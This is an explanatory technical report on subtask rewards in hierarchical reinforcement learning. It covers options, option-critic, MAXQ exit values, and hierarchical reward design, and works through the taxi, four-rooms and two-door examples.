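# Option-Specific Rewards in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and the Case for Having Experts Specify Them

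## Options, subtasks and the rewards that train them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Hierarchical reinforcement learning extends this method to long tasks by splitting them into subtasks, learning a way of behaving for each, and learning separately when to use which. Many such systems also give each subtask its own reward, separate from the reward for the whole task. In most cases, a person who knows the task has chosen these extra rewards.

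### A taxi on a grid

The taxi problem in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) illustrates the basic vocabulary. A taxi drives on a five-by-five grid, where a passenger waits at one of four marked squares and wants to reach one of the four. The taxi has six *actions*: move one square north, south, east or west, pick the passenger up, or put the passenger down. Every action brings a *reward* of −1, a successful delivery brings 20 more, and a pickup or putdown in the wrong place brings −10. Delivery ends the episode.

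The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. Here that means the taxi's square, the passenger's whereabouts (one of the marked squares, or inside the taxi) and the destination, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on. Most work shrinks later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return is

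r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and a point that comes soon counts for more than a point that comes late. Dietterich's taxi needs no discount, because its episodes end, but the sums below use γ = 0.9 to show the effect. Finally, the *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the return to expect from starting there and following that policy.

When the passenger is in the taxi and the taxi is on the destination square, the best action is to put the passenger down. This earns −1 + 20 = 19 and ends the episode, so the state has a value of 19 under the best policy. One square away, the taxi must move first, so the value is −1 + 0.9 × 19 = 16.1. Two squares away, it is −1 + 0.9 × 16.1 = 13.49. The Bellman equation relates each state's value to the next state's value in this way. Many learning methods start with rough estimates of the values and apply the equation repeatedly until the estimates converge.

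It also shows why long tasks are hard. In a "flat" method, one without a hierarchy, the effect of those 20 points has to spread back along the path one step at a time, so, as Dietterich notes, the length of the path determines how much training the method needs.

### Options and the two-level loop

The most widely used remedy comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for a problem like the taxi's, in which the current state and action fix the odds of what comes next.) They defined an *option* as a way of behaving that can last several steps. It has three components:

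- a policy π, which chooses actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for every state the probability that the option stops there;
- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start.

Their example is an option for opening a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. Its termination condition is met when the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states with a door. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step. Later work often drops the initiation set for simplicity, as Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) do in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

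An agent with options makes decisions at two levels. A high-level policy observes the state and picks an option. The option's own policy then picks actions until its termination condition is met, and the high-level policy picks again. In the taxi problem, the high-level policy might have just two options, *Get* (drive to the passenger and pick up) and *Put* (drive to the destination and put down), so it would need only two decisions to complete the task. Some agents built on language models use the same arrangement, though *HiPER* (2026) replaces the fixed list of options with subgoals in open vocabulary.

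Sutton, Precup and Singh showed the gain in a grid of four rooms. They supplied options for walking to each doorway and ran a standard planning procedure that computes the value of every state. With single steps, correct values spread from the goal by one square per iteration. With the doorway options, correct values covered all four rooms in two iterations. The goal was itself a doorway, which they admit is a particularly favourable case. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could no longer solve the task, and the planner needed single steps as well. So a set of options speeds up the search but also limits what it can find.

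Running each option to its end is also a design choice. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) describes a small grid world with a reward of −1 per step, where an agent that always finishes its subtask gets a total reward of −12. Letting the same agent reconsider its subtask at every step raises the total to −11, and training the high-level policy to work this way raises it to −8. Most of the systems below still let options finish, which also keeps the arithmetic simplest.

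### What the high-level policy sees

To choose well among options, the high-level policy needs to know how each one does on the main task. The usual measure is the main-task reward that accumulates while the option runs. For an option o that starts in state s and stops after k steps, it is

r(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ]

where E stands for the average over everything random, including k itself.

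If the taxi is two squares from the passenger, *Get* takes two moves and a pickup. At −1 per step, the option's accumulated reward is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. This counts as the reward for one decision by the high-level policy, and the value of the next state is discounted by γ³ = 0.729 because the option took three steps. If the destination is four squares from the passenger, extending the earlier sums by two squares gives the state after the pickup a value of about 9.03, so choosing *Get* is worth −2.71 + 0.729 × 9.03, or about 3.87. Adding up all eight discounted rewards of the trip gives the same figure, so grouping steps into an option loses nothing about the main task. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that any MDP with a fixed set of options is a *semi-Markov decision process*, a decision problem with actions of varying length, so the existing theory for such problems applies.

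Suppose a clumsier version of *Get* wanders for two extra moves before the pickup, giving it an accumulated reward of about −4.10. The high-level policy can use the option less in response, but that does not improve the option itself. Improving it requires training the option's own policy or writing one by hand.

### Three ways to define a subtask

The definition of an option contains no reward. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that an option need not optimise anything. Dietterich lists three ways for a programmer to define a subtask, which differ in how much the programmer writes and how much the agent learns.

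The programmer can write a *complete policy* for the option. In the four rooms, the policies for walking to the doorways were already written, and the agent only learned or planned when to use them. The subtask needs no reward because the agent learns nothing inside it. However, somebody must hand-code competent behaviour, which is difficult in real problems, and that difficulty is often the reason for using reinforcement learning.

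A *partial policy* fixes some decisions and leaves others open, so the programmer has less to specify than with a complete policy. In Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell's hierarchies of abstract machines, the programmer writes the partial policy as a finite-state machine. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, the program might require the agent to carry any object it picks up to a door, but leave it to learn which object to pick up. The agent learns to make the remaining choices by maximising the main-task reward within the program's limits.

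The remaining way to define a subtask is to give it a *stopping condition and a local reward*. The programmer specifies when the subtask ends and how good each ending is, and the agent learns the behaviour. Of these approaches, only this one gives the subtask its own reward. Dietterich's MAXQ method uses it, with a local "pseudo-reward" that applies to the states in which a subtask stops.

Dietterich acknowledges that the programmer must guess the relative desirability of the states where a subtask might end, and that learning does not correct a poor guess. When the programmer instead specifies complete or partial policies, the learning algorithms guarantee the best behaviour those constraints allow. With local rewards, MAXQ guarantees only that each subtask does well by its own reward given the subtasks beneath it, and the combination may fall short of what the hierarchy could have achieved.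 Dietterich accepts this risk because a subtask with a clear stopping condition can ignore most of the state, which greatly reduces what the agent must learn. For example, the destination is irrelevant while the taxi is fetching the passenger, so the agent need not learn the same route again for each of four destinations.

Dietterich places options under complete policies, "at least in the simple form." This is accurate for most of the 1999 paper, but in its last technical section Sutton, Precup and Singh train options with what they call subgoal values. The designer assigns a number to each state where the option may stop, and the option learns to maximise the reward along the way plus the number for the state where it stops. For a doorway option, they assigned +1 to the target doorway and 0 to every state outside the room, including the other doorway. With all other rewards at zero, the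 agent learned the values for all eight options by moving at random, and with them how to reach each door. An option can therefore come from any of the three routes, so readers can't tell from the word "option" alone whether a subtask reward was used.

### Two rewards for the same three steps

A hierarchical agent of this last kind has two reward signals, and their names in the literature are easy to confuse. The *subtask reward* trains the option, and the *high-level reward*, which arrives when an option ends, trains the policy that picks among options. Klissarov and colleagues call the first the "option reward" and use "option-level reward" for the accumulated main-task reward that the higher level receives.

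In the taxi example, suppose a designer trains *Get* on a subtask reward of 1 for a successful pickup and 0 for everything else. If the taxi makes two moves and then a pickup, the option earns 0.81, because the reward of 1 arrives on the third step and is discounted. The high-level policy receives −2.71 for the same three steps. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things about the same behaviour. Changing the subtask reward affects the second number only by changing what the taxi does.

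Liu and Jing build this separation into their formalism. Each task in their hierarchy has a set of child tasks, a termination function, a reward for each step and an exit reward for the state it ends in. Their value function has separate labels for the task whose rewards are being added up and the part of the agent currently making the decision.

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for 40 billion steps on NetHack, a long dungeon game, with a separate reward signal for each level of the hierarchy. The high-level policy learns from a "scout" reward for revealing new parts of the map. The low-level policy has five hand-picked rewards: scouting again, going back up a level, getting better armour, eating, and gaining experience. The high-level policy picks a weighting of the five and a duration of between 1 and 128 steps, and the low-level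 policy learns to maximise the weighted sum. An earlier method, Scalable Option Learning, gives each option exactly one reward from the list and trains it without regard to the other options. As the list grew from two rewards to five, Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces generally improved and Scalable Option Learning got worse. Whether the same rewards helped or hurt depended on how the high-level policy could use them, so it makes little sense to judge a subtask reward in isolation.

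The two signals can also be the same, as in the option-critic and other methods that train both levels only on the main-task reward. The high-level reward can also contain more than the accumulated main-task reward. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) lets a designer add a term, for instance to favour one order of subtasks over another.

### Workers and managers

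Rewarding the lower level separately is an older idea than the options framework. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes a hierarchical system that learns to solve a maze. Dayan and Hinton divided the maze into quarters, and each quarter into quarters again, and assigned a learning module, called a "manager", to every region at every level. A manager instructs the module below it to move to a neighbouring region or to search the current one for the goal, and rewards it for doing so.

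Dayan and Hinton called their central principle reward hiding. A lower module is rewarded for carrying out its manager's order even if the order doesn't serve the manager's own goal, and it gets nothing if it disobeys but happens to satisfy that goal. This lets the lower levels become competent before the agent as a whole has ever succeeded. On a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal learner was slower than ordinary flat learning at first and then overtook it, and the pattern was similar after they moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune either learner and advised care in reading the curves. They also noted a drawback, that each module must learn to carry out every order its manager could give, sensible or not.

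Reward hiding deliberately rewards a worker for carrying out its orders, whether or not they are useful. Whoever sets the orders is responsible for making them useful. In the maze task, the managers learned which orders to give, but people had specified the possible orders and divided the maze into regions.

### Who counts as an expert

In Dietterich's account, a programmer designs the hierarchy, much as one designs the modules of a computer program. The designer can also be a domain specialist who knows taxis or chemical plants and perhaps nothing about learning algorithms. Dietterich compares designing hierarchies by hand to the early days of belief networks, a way of representing probabilities, when a knowledge engineer drew the structure and domain experts supplied the numbers. Researchers later learned to extract first the numbers and then the structure from data, and Dietterich hoped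 that hierarchies would eventually be learned from data too.

The third kind of expert is a *user* who states requirements. In one example from Qian and colleagues, a user requires a kitchen robot to avoid a stool on its way to pick up or drop an egg, and a language model turns that instruction into reward code. They reserve "expert-specified" for rewards that people write by hand, but the user also supplies knowledge that the agent has no other way to get, so this report uses "expert" for all three. The programmer may misjudge what matters in the domain, while the user may not know how a number in the reward changes a policy.

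Klissarov and colleagues report that a hierarchy from a human expert can dramatically ease an agent's exploration and learning, but that one poorly suited to the environment can make exploration pathologically poor. Sutton, Precup and Singh assumed that the subgoals were given and left it to others to decide where they come from. It remains open who should write subtask rewards and what happens to the agent as a whole when those rewards are wrong.

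## Deciding whether a subtask needs its own reward

A designer with a set of options can train all of them on the main-task reward or write a separate reward for each. Using the main-task reward takes less work because it already exists and nobody has to guess what a good subtask looks like. It also can't train an option to work against the main task. But it gives every option the same thing to learn.

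### Option-critic: one reward for every option

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) presents the best-known method of this kind. The designer specifies only the number of options. The agent simultaneously learns the high-level policy and each option's policy and termination condition from the main-task reward alone.

The critic is the part of the agent that estimates values. For every state s, option o and action a, it estimates Q(s, o, a), the expected main-task return after taking a in s while o is running. Averaging this over the actions the option might take gives Q(s, o), the value of running o from s. V(s) is the value of s when the high-level policy is free to choose any option.

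1. The running option's policy picks an action. The agent receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′.
2. The agent moves its estimate Q(s, o, a) towards r + γ[(1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) V(s′)], where β(s′) is the probability that the option stops in s′. The bracket averages over two possibilities: the option carries on, or it stops and the high-level policy chooses again.
3. The agent changes the option's policy to make actions with a high Q(s, o, a) more likely.
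4. The agent compares Q(s′, o) with V(s′). If carrying on is worth less than choosing again, it raises β(s′), and if carrying on is worth more, it lowers β(s′).
5. If the option stops, the high-level policy picks another, usually the one with the highest estimated value and occasionally one at random.

Bacon and colleagues see an advantage over subtask rewards in their update, which accounts for how a small change inside one option affects the return of the whole task. A method with subtask rewards improves each option according to that option's own reward, without considering this effect.

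Because of the same property, nothing in the rewards distinguishes one option from another. In the formalism of step rewards and exit rewards used in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, an option-critic option earns the main-task reward at every step and, when it stops, the main-task value V(s) of the state it stops in. Take the taxi from the previous section, with the passenger aboard and the destination two squares away. Under the best policy this state is worth 13.49, so an option earns 13.49 whether it stops here or drives on and delivers the passenger. A move towards the destination is worth 13.49 and a move away only about 9.03, but these values are the same for every option. Apart from ties, each option's best policy is therefore the best policy for the whole task. If the options end up different, it is because of their random starting points and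 the states in which the agent happened to use them.

Options do sometimes develop useful differences. Bacon and colleagues trained an option-critic agent with two options on the Atari game Seaquest, and one option specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. With eight options, their agent beat an earlier network without options in three of the four Atari games tested. In the four-rooms grid, they moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, and option-critic recovered faster on average over 350 runs than two flat learners. The options also tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways were useful.

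### Why the options often come out alike

Bacon and colleagues noticed that training on the return tends to shorten options. They expected this, because single actions are enough to solve any MDP and options that last several steps can do no better. They added a margin of 0.01 to the comparison in step 4 so that an option keeps running when its value is close to the best. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) replaces the margin with a "deliberation cost", which *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) interprets as how much better a new option must be before it replaces the current one. Options can also run too long. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes runs in which a single option never stopped and took over the entire task, which leaves the agent an ordinary flat learner, just as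 one-step options do.

Sutton and colleagues trained option-critic with four options on a four-room grid and examined the options it learned. The agent received a reward of +1 at the goal and −1 for each step in one region, and its moves went in the intended direction only two times in three. It learned near-optimal behaviour and consistently reached the goal, but it rarely learned four distinct, useful options, and some of the options' policies looked random in most of the grid. In the run they present as representative, one option usually carried the agent from the start to a hallway and another took it from there to the goal.

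Sutton and colleagues see two problems with option-critic. It learns only from the behaviour it is currently producing, so an option gets little training in states it seldom visits. It also sets the value of stopping in a state equal to that state's estimated value, which makes each subtask nearly a copy of the main task. They therefore recommend giving each subtask its own stopping values, which should differ from the estimated state values. They doubt that a deliberation cost would fully solve these problems, because the training data would still be narrow.

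*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) re-examines the original four-rooms experiment and finds a further cause. The experiment's settings made each option's policy commit almost completely to the first action that looked good in a state. The option then hardly ever tried other actions there, so it never corrected a bad choice. The paper calls this "policy necrosis" and finds it in about 59% of states for a typical option, whether the agent has one option or eight. Adding options reduced the share of states in which every option was wrong from 59% to 4%, but it did not improve any individual option.

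The repair was to make the options take a random action 10% of the time during the second half of training. With one option, this reduced the expected number of steps to the goal from 307 to 55. With eight options and no repair, the expected number was 56. In a version of the task that subtracts 1 point per step, agents that explored this way throughout training took more steps as options were added, from 37 with one option to 85 with eight.

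Liu and Jing also show that the learned stopping rule gives no reliable benefit. If the agent uses the same values to decide when to stop an option as it does to choose one, the current option can never be worth more than the best available one, so the rule ends every option after a single step. Forcing options to stop after every step did not reduce the benefit of adding them.

This doesn't fully explain what Sutton and colleagues saw. They used a different implementation, and their policies looked random, which suggests too little training, whereas a necrotic policy assigns high probability to wrong actions. But the repair supports their point about shared objectives. Once one option works properly, the others are unnecessary, at least on a single task of this size.

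Designers can also directly train options to differ. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) adds a bonus to the reward when options behave differently, and encourages them to stop in states where the available options are diverse. It reports better exploration and performance. However, a diversity bonus doesn't specify what each option is for, so an expert who wants one option to fetch passengers and another to deliver them still has to provide that information.

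### What a separate reward adds

The most immediate benefit of giving an option its own reward is that it can start learning sooner. In the four rooms, the main-task reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, so an option trained on this reward learns nothing until the agent first reaches the goal. An option rewarded for reaching a doorway can start learning the first time the agent wanders through one. Klissarov and colleagues add that dividing a task into segments makes it easier to tell whether a particular segment succeeded, and so to find mistakes. The four-rooms results fit this account. Before the goal moved, option-critic, whose options have no rewards of their own, learned at about the same rate as the flat methods.

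A separate reward also makes an option easier to reuse. An option-critic option earns V(s) when it stops, and moving the goal changes V(s) in every room. A doorway option with its own reward has the same best policy wherever the goal is. Option-critic's quick recovery after the goal moved shows that options trained on the main-task reward can also transfer to some extent, but the new goal in that experiment was fairly close to the old one. Klissarov and colleagues illustrate the limits of reuse with a ready-made door-opening skill, which saves a robot from relearning the motor control but may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

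Finally, an option with its own reward can ignore parts of the state. For example, *Get* can ignore the passenger's destination. If *Get* earns 1 for a successful pickup, its values depend only on which of 25 squares the taxi is in and which of four locations the passenger is waiting at, so the agent has 100 values to learn. Under the main-task reward with V(s) at the end, the route to the passenger is still the same for every destination, but the values differ. The state after the pickup has a value of 13.49 if the destination is two squares away and 9.03 if it is four, and this difference affects the value of every square on the way to the passenger. The agent then has to learn a separate set of 100 values for each of the four destinations.

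These benefits depend on choosing subtasks that are easier than the main task. Bacon and colleagues note that learning to reach a subgoal can, in the worst case, take as much work as solving the entire task. Separate rewards also remove the automatic link between an option's training and the main task. Matthews and colleagues explain that in Scalable Option Learning, the method that Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces improved on, each option learns as though it would stay in control for the rest of the episode, so its training doesn't prepare it to leave the next option in a good position. The two approaches can also be mixed, since Bacon and colleagues note that option-critic can train its options on added subtask rewards if a designer wants them.

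### Requirements that a flat reward cannot express

The benefits so far concern how fast an agent learns and how much it can reuse. Qian and colleagues make a different argument, about what a designer is able to ask for. They consider behaviour specifications, which are requirements on how a task is done beyond whether it is completed. The usual way to add one is a flat reward r(s, a), which depends only on the state and the action. They propose two functions instead:

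- The *low-level reward* r_L(s, o, a) depends on the state, the option now running and the action. It trains the options, so it is a subtask reward in the terms used here.
- The *high-level reward* r_H(o⁻, s, o) depends on the previous option o⁻, the state in which the agent is choosing, and the option it chooses. It trains the high-level policy.

Any flat reward can be written in this form by ignoring the extra inputs, so the pair can express everything a flat reward can. Qian and colleagues prove that the pair can also express more, with one property for each function.

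Their first property concerns the order of subtasks. In Rescue World, a simulated disaster zone, a robot delivers food and medical supplies, and the designer wants it to deliver all of one type before switching to the other. Suppose the robot has just made a delivery, is carrying nothing, and has one food parcel and one medical kit left to collect. Call this state s\*, and suppose it does not include what the robot delivered last.

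1. If the last delivery was food, the robot should fetch the food next. If it was medicine, the robot should fetch the medicine next.
2. Under a flat reward, the return from s\* onwards depends only on the states and actions that follow. Let F be the best return available if the robot fetches the food next, and M the best return if it fetches the medicine next. Both numbers are the same whatever the robot delivered last.
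3. The requirement needs F to be greater than M after a food delivery, and M to be greater than F after a medical delivery. No pair of numbers satisfies both.
4. The high-level reward takes the previous option as an input, so the designer can pay a bonus for fetching food after delivering food and for fetching medicine after delivering medicine. If the bonus outweighs any difference in distance, the robot follows the requirement in both cases.

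Their second property concerns how the agent carries out a subtask. In iTHOR, a simulated household, a robot moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink, and it should keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. Suppose the robot is near the stool with nothing in its gripper. It may be on its way to an egg or to an apple, but the state is the same in both cases. The robot loses d points for the extra steps it takes to go around the stool.

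1. A flat reward can include a penalty c for passing close to the stool. Because the state and action are the same, the penalty applies on both errands.
2. To make the robot go around when it is fetching an egg, c must be greater than d. To let it take the direct route when it is fetching an apple, c must be less than d. No single penalty does both.
3. The low-level reward takes the current option as an input, so the designer can charge c during the egg options and nothing during the apple options.

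The difficulty arises only while the gripper is empty. Once the robot holds an egg, the state shows it, so a flat reward can apply the penalty at the right times.

### Hand-written rewards in three simulated tasks

In an appendix, Qian and colleagues test whether ordinary learning algorithms can use this extra freedom. Human experts wrote both the flat and the hierarchical rewards, so the results don't depend on how well a language model writes reward code, which their main experiments test. A third set of agents received no added reward for the specifications.

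Rescue World and iTHOR each have eight subtasks. In Rescue World, the agent must follow the rule about delivering one type at a time and avoid hazardous zones while carrying supplies. In iTHOR, the robot must deliver a different type of item from the one before and avoid the stool during errands involving eggs. In Kitchen, the third task, the agent must chop the vegetables for a salad in a preferred order. The options in Kitchen have fixed policies, so the agent learns only the high-level policy.

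| Task | Added reward | Score for order | Score for execution | Total | Runs with perfect scores on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | None | 11.22 | −16.46 | 73.80 | 0% |
| Rescue World | Flat | 6.84 | −0.32 | 85.88 | 0% |
| Rescue World | Hierarchical | 20.00 | −1.00 | 97.15 | 80% |
| iTHOR | None | 4.10 | −23.38 | 12.31 | 0% |
| iTHOR | Flat | 7.80 | 0.00 | 35.41 | 0% |
| iTHOR | Hierarchical | 15.00 | 0.00 | 42.61 | 100% |
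| Kitchen | None | 0.00 | – | 0.75 | 0% |
| Kitchen | Flat | 0.40 | – | 1.10 | 100% |
| Kitchen | Hierarchical | 0.40 | – | 1.10 | 100% |

The total also includes the task reward, and in Kitchen the last column covers order alone. In the two tasks where the order depends on the previous delivery, hierarchical rewards produced a perfect order in every run and flat rewards never did. In Rescue World, adding the flat reward led to a lower order score than adding none. For hazardous zones, the two kinds of reward did about equally well, as expected from the argument, because the state shows whether the robot is carrying something.

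The two rewards tied on execution in iTHOR, but the robot behaved differently under them. With the flat reward, it avoided the stool during every option, including the apple errands. This counted as perfect because the score penalises going near the stool on an egg errand but does not penalise needless detours on other errands. With the hierarchical reward, the robot avoided the stool only on egg errands, as the designer had asked. Whether the difference matters depends on how undesirable a detour is. For a safety rule, a designer might well accept a robot that is too careful.

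The experiment scores agents with the same hierarchical rewards that trained the winning agents, so the results show that the algorithms can optimise such rewards but leave open whether people would be happier with the behaviour. The percentages are all multiples of 20, which suggests about five runs per condition. In every condition, each option also had its own reward for completing its subtask, so the experiment compares two ways of adding requirements to options that already have separate rewards. It doesn't test option-critic's approach of training everything on the main-task reward.

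### Putting the options into the state

A flat reward fails in the two proofs because the state leaves out the current and previous options. An obvious objection is that the designer could add them to the state. The enlarged state would be (o⁻, o, s) plus a marker for whether the current option has just started. A reward on this state can give r_L(s, o, a) at every step and add r_H(o⁻, s, o) on the first step of each option. It depends only on the enlarged state and the action, and it distinguishes every case in the two proofs.

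The objection is correct, and the formalism of Qian and colleagues already contains most of it. They define the high-level state as the pair of previous option and current state in order to show that the high-level problem is a proper semi-Markov decision process. Their low-level reward is an ordinary reward on states and actions for any fixed option. Bacon and colleagues also treat pairs of states and options as an enlarged state in their derivation. The two properties therefore describe what a reward can express when the state omits some information, and they don't show that a hierarchy can express something that no ordinary decision problem could.

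For example, the state in Kitchen shows which vegetables the agent has already chopped, so a flat reward can enforce the order, and the experts' version did so in every run. A flat reward might also work in Rescue World if every episode started with the same known stock of two food parcels and two medical kits. A state with one parcel and two kits left would then show that the robot had started on the food, and the reward could encourage it to deliver the other parcel next. The rule in iTHOR is harder to recover from the state. Suppose there are two apples and two eggs, and one of each is in the sink. The robot could have delivered them in either order, and the right next item depends on that order.

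The hierarchical reward has a similar limit. Since r_H has access to only one previous option, it can't require a robot to deliver in pairs, with two apples, then two eggs, then two apples. After an apple, the right choice depends on whether the delivery before it was also an apple. The designer would again have to add the missing history to the state. Reward machines, which track progress through a task with a finite-state machine, are a more general way to store such history. Qian and colleagues say that researchers have not yet studied how easily people can specify them.

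The narrower result is still useful to a designer. The current option is what the agent is trying to do, which can't be determined from sensor readings of the kitchen while the gripper is empty. A hierarchical agent already has this information, in a small set of named subtasks that a person can refer to. Using the current option in a reward is also easier than reconstructing it. When language models wrote the rewards in Kitchen, only one flat version captured the chopping order, even though flat rewards are sufficient there.

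Keeping two rewards also lets the designer choose which requirements each level of the agent learns from. If both levels trained on the combined reward over the enlarged state, the policy for carrying an egg would also learn from bonuses for the order of later deliveries. With r_L and r_H separate, the designer can change the preferred order and retrain only the high-level policy.

### When one shared reward is enough

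The case for separate rewards is weakest when the agent has one task to learn, nobody plans to reuse its options, and ordinary exploration reaches the reward often enough to learn from. In Liu and Jing's four-rooms experiments, a single option with adequate exploration solved the task, and adding more options made the agent slower. A designer in this position should first check whether a well-tuned flat learner is enough, because a hierarchy may seem useful only because it compensates for a fault in the learning algorithm.

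A shared reward is also enough when the desired behaviour can be specified using only the state and action, such as avoiding hazards while carrying supplies, where the state shows whether the agent is carrying them. To test this, the designer can check whether any two situations have the same state but call for different behaviour. If none do, the reward does not have to depend on the option, although including the option may make the reward easier to write.

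Options can share a reward and still become distinct if something else divides the work between them. Hihn and Braun (2020), in *Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems*, train several sub-policies on the same reward but subtract a penalty for processing information. The penalty grows the further a sub-policy's choice of action in a given state departs from its usual behaviour. A sub-policy that handles only a narrow range of situations can act in much the same way throughout and incur little penalty, so training favours dividing the states among specialists. Like the diversity bonus, the penalty leaves the designer little say over which specialist does what.

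A fixed stopping rule gives the designer that control. If *Get* can end only with a successful pickup, the designer can train it on the main-task reward of −1 per step, with no extra reward at the end. Wasted moves lower the total reward, so the option learns a direct route and remains distinct from *Put*. This works because *Get* can end in only one way. If the taxi could also stop at a fuel station or give up on the passenger, a reward of −1 per step would favour the closest ending, and the designer would have to specify how much each ending is worth.

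## Valuing the ways a subtask can end

A subtask that can end in several ways needs a number, called an exit value, for each ending. In Dietterich's MAXQ method, the designer must supply these values, so it is a good example of what they do and how they can go wrong.

### The parts of a MAXQ subtask

The designer gives every subtask a stopping condition, a list of permitted actions, and a pseudo-reward (the exit value) for each end state. The permitted actions can be single actions or other subtasks, known as the subtask's children. The exit value is added to the main-task reward that the subtask collects along the way.

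In the taxi problem, the whole task is called *Root*, and its children are *Get* and *Put*. Both can call *Navigate(t)*, which drives the taxi to the marked square t. *Get* can also use the pickup action, and *Put* can use the putdown action. *Navigate* permits only the four moves, so the taxi never wastes a step trying to pick somebody up on the way.

To find the value of a state, MAXQ adds up what each level of the hierarchy still has to earn. Suppose that the taxi is one square south of the passenger and that the destination is seven squares from the pickup. Without a discount, the sum is simple:

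1. The move north earns −1 and completes *Navigate*.
2. Completing *Get* then takes a pickup, which earns −1.
3. Completing *Root* takes seven moves and a putdown, which earn −8, and the delivery earns 20. That makes 12.

The state is worth −1 − 1 + 12 = 10. Each level stores only its own part of the sum. Dietterich calls this part the completion function C(i, s, a), which is the expected reward from the rest of subtask i after its child a, started in state s, has finished.

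### Two estimates for each subtask

Exit values complicate this sum because the main-task reward doesn't include them. Suppose a subtask takes five moves, at −1 each, to reach an ending with an exit value of −2. Its total is −7 under its own reward but −5 under the main-task reward. The parent separately estimates the reward for the rest of the task. If that estimate is −2, the parent should get −5 − 2 = −7. If it used the subtask's −7 instead of −5, it would count the −2 twice and get −9.

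MAXQ-Q, the learning algorithm for MAXQ, therefore keeps two completion estimates for each subtask. The estimate C̃ includes the exit values and determines the subtask's policy. The estimate C leaves them out, and the parent uses it to judge how well the subtask serves the main task. The agent updates both from the same experience:

1. While running subtask i in state s, the agent picks a child a, runs it until it stops after N steps, and observes the new state s′.
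2. It finds the child a\* with the highest value of C̃(i, s′, a′) + V(a′, s′), where V(a′, s′) is the main-task reward it expects to collect while running a′.
3. It moves C̃(i, s, a) towards γᴺ[R̃(s′) + C̃(i, s′, a\*) + V(a\*, s′)], where R̃(s′) is the exit value. R̃(s′) is zero unless s′ is an end state, and if s′ is an end state, the other two terms are zero.
4. It moves C(i, s, a) towards γᴺ[C(i, s′, a\*) + V(a\*, s′)]. It uses the same a\* as before, even if a different child would look better without the exit values.

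Because of the last step, C measures the behaviour the subtask has learned. A badly chosen exit value can therefore spoil that behaviour, but it doesn't distort the parent's estimate of the reward the subtask will earn.

### Best in each part, best as a whole

Dietterich proved that MAXQ-Q converges to a *recursively optimal* policy, in which each subtask's policy maximizes that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A *hierarchically optimal* policy has the highest main-task return of any policy the hierarchy allows. Hierarchical optimality is the stronger property and remains a goal for current work. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026), for example, defines the learner's target as the best value achievable within the hierarchy, which usually differs from the best value achievable without one.

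Two policies can be equally good by a subtask's own reward but end in different states, leaving the parent task with different problems. Dietterich had to break every tie by a fixed order of preference among the actions to get a unique result.

Some planning methods assume that the distinction makes no difference. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (2022) explicitly assumes that the best policies for each part combine into the best overall policy. This greatly reduces computation, because the planner solves I problems with S/I states each and one small problem with I states, instead of one problem with S states. The assumption is safe when every subtask has a single end state, but it can fail when a subtask has two or more. Dietterich suggests that earlier researchers overlooked this problem because they studied only subtasks with a single end state.

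### A room with two doors

In Dietterich's example, a robot starts somewhere in the left room of a two-room maze and has to reach a goal in the right room. It can move north, south or east, and each move earns a reward of −1. The wall between the rooms has an upper door and a lower door. The designer defines two subtasks: *Exit*, which ends when the robot leaves the left room, and *GotoGoal*, which ends when it reaches the goal. The designer gives both doors an exit value of 0.

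The goal is two moves from the cell just beyond the upper door and six moves from the cell just beyond the lower door. From one cell in the left room, the robot needs five moves to get through the upper door and three to get through the lower one.

| Exit values (upper, lower) | *Exit* reward via upper door | *Exit* reward via lower door | Door chosen | Main-task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −5 | −3 | Lower | −3 − 6 = −9 |
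| −2, −6 | −5 − 2 = −7 | −3 − 6 = −9 | Upper | −5 − 2 = −7 |

When the exits have equal values, the robot takes the shortest way out of the room and then the shortest way to the goal. Each subtask's policy is optimal for its own reward, so the overall policy is recursively optimal. It isn't hierarchically optimal, because the same two subtasks could have earned −7.

The loss depends on where the robot starts. The upper door saves four moves in the right room, so it is better whenever it is less than four moves farther away. From a cell four moves from both doors, equal exit values produce a tie, and the order of the actions determines whether the robot earns −6 or −10. The loss also has no upper limit. If the passage behind the lower door were 100 moves longer, the robot in the table would still take the lower door and earn −109 instead of −7. Cao and Ray (2012) make the same general point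 in *Bayesian Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, that a recursively optimal policy can be arbitrarily worse than a hierarchically optimal one.

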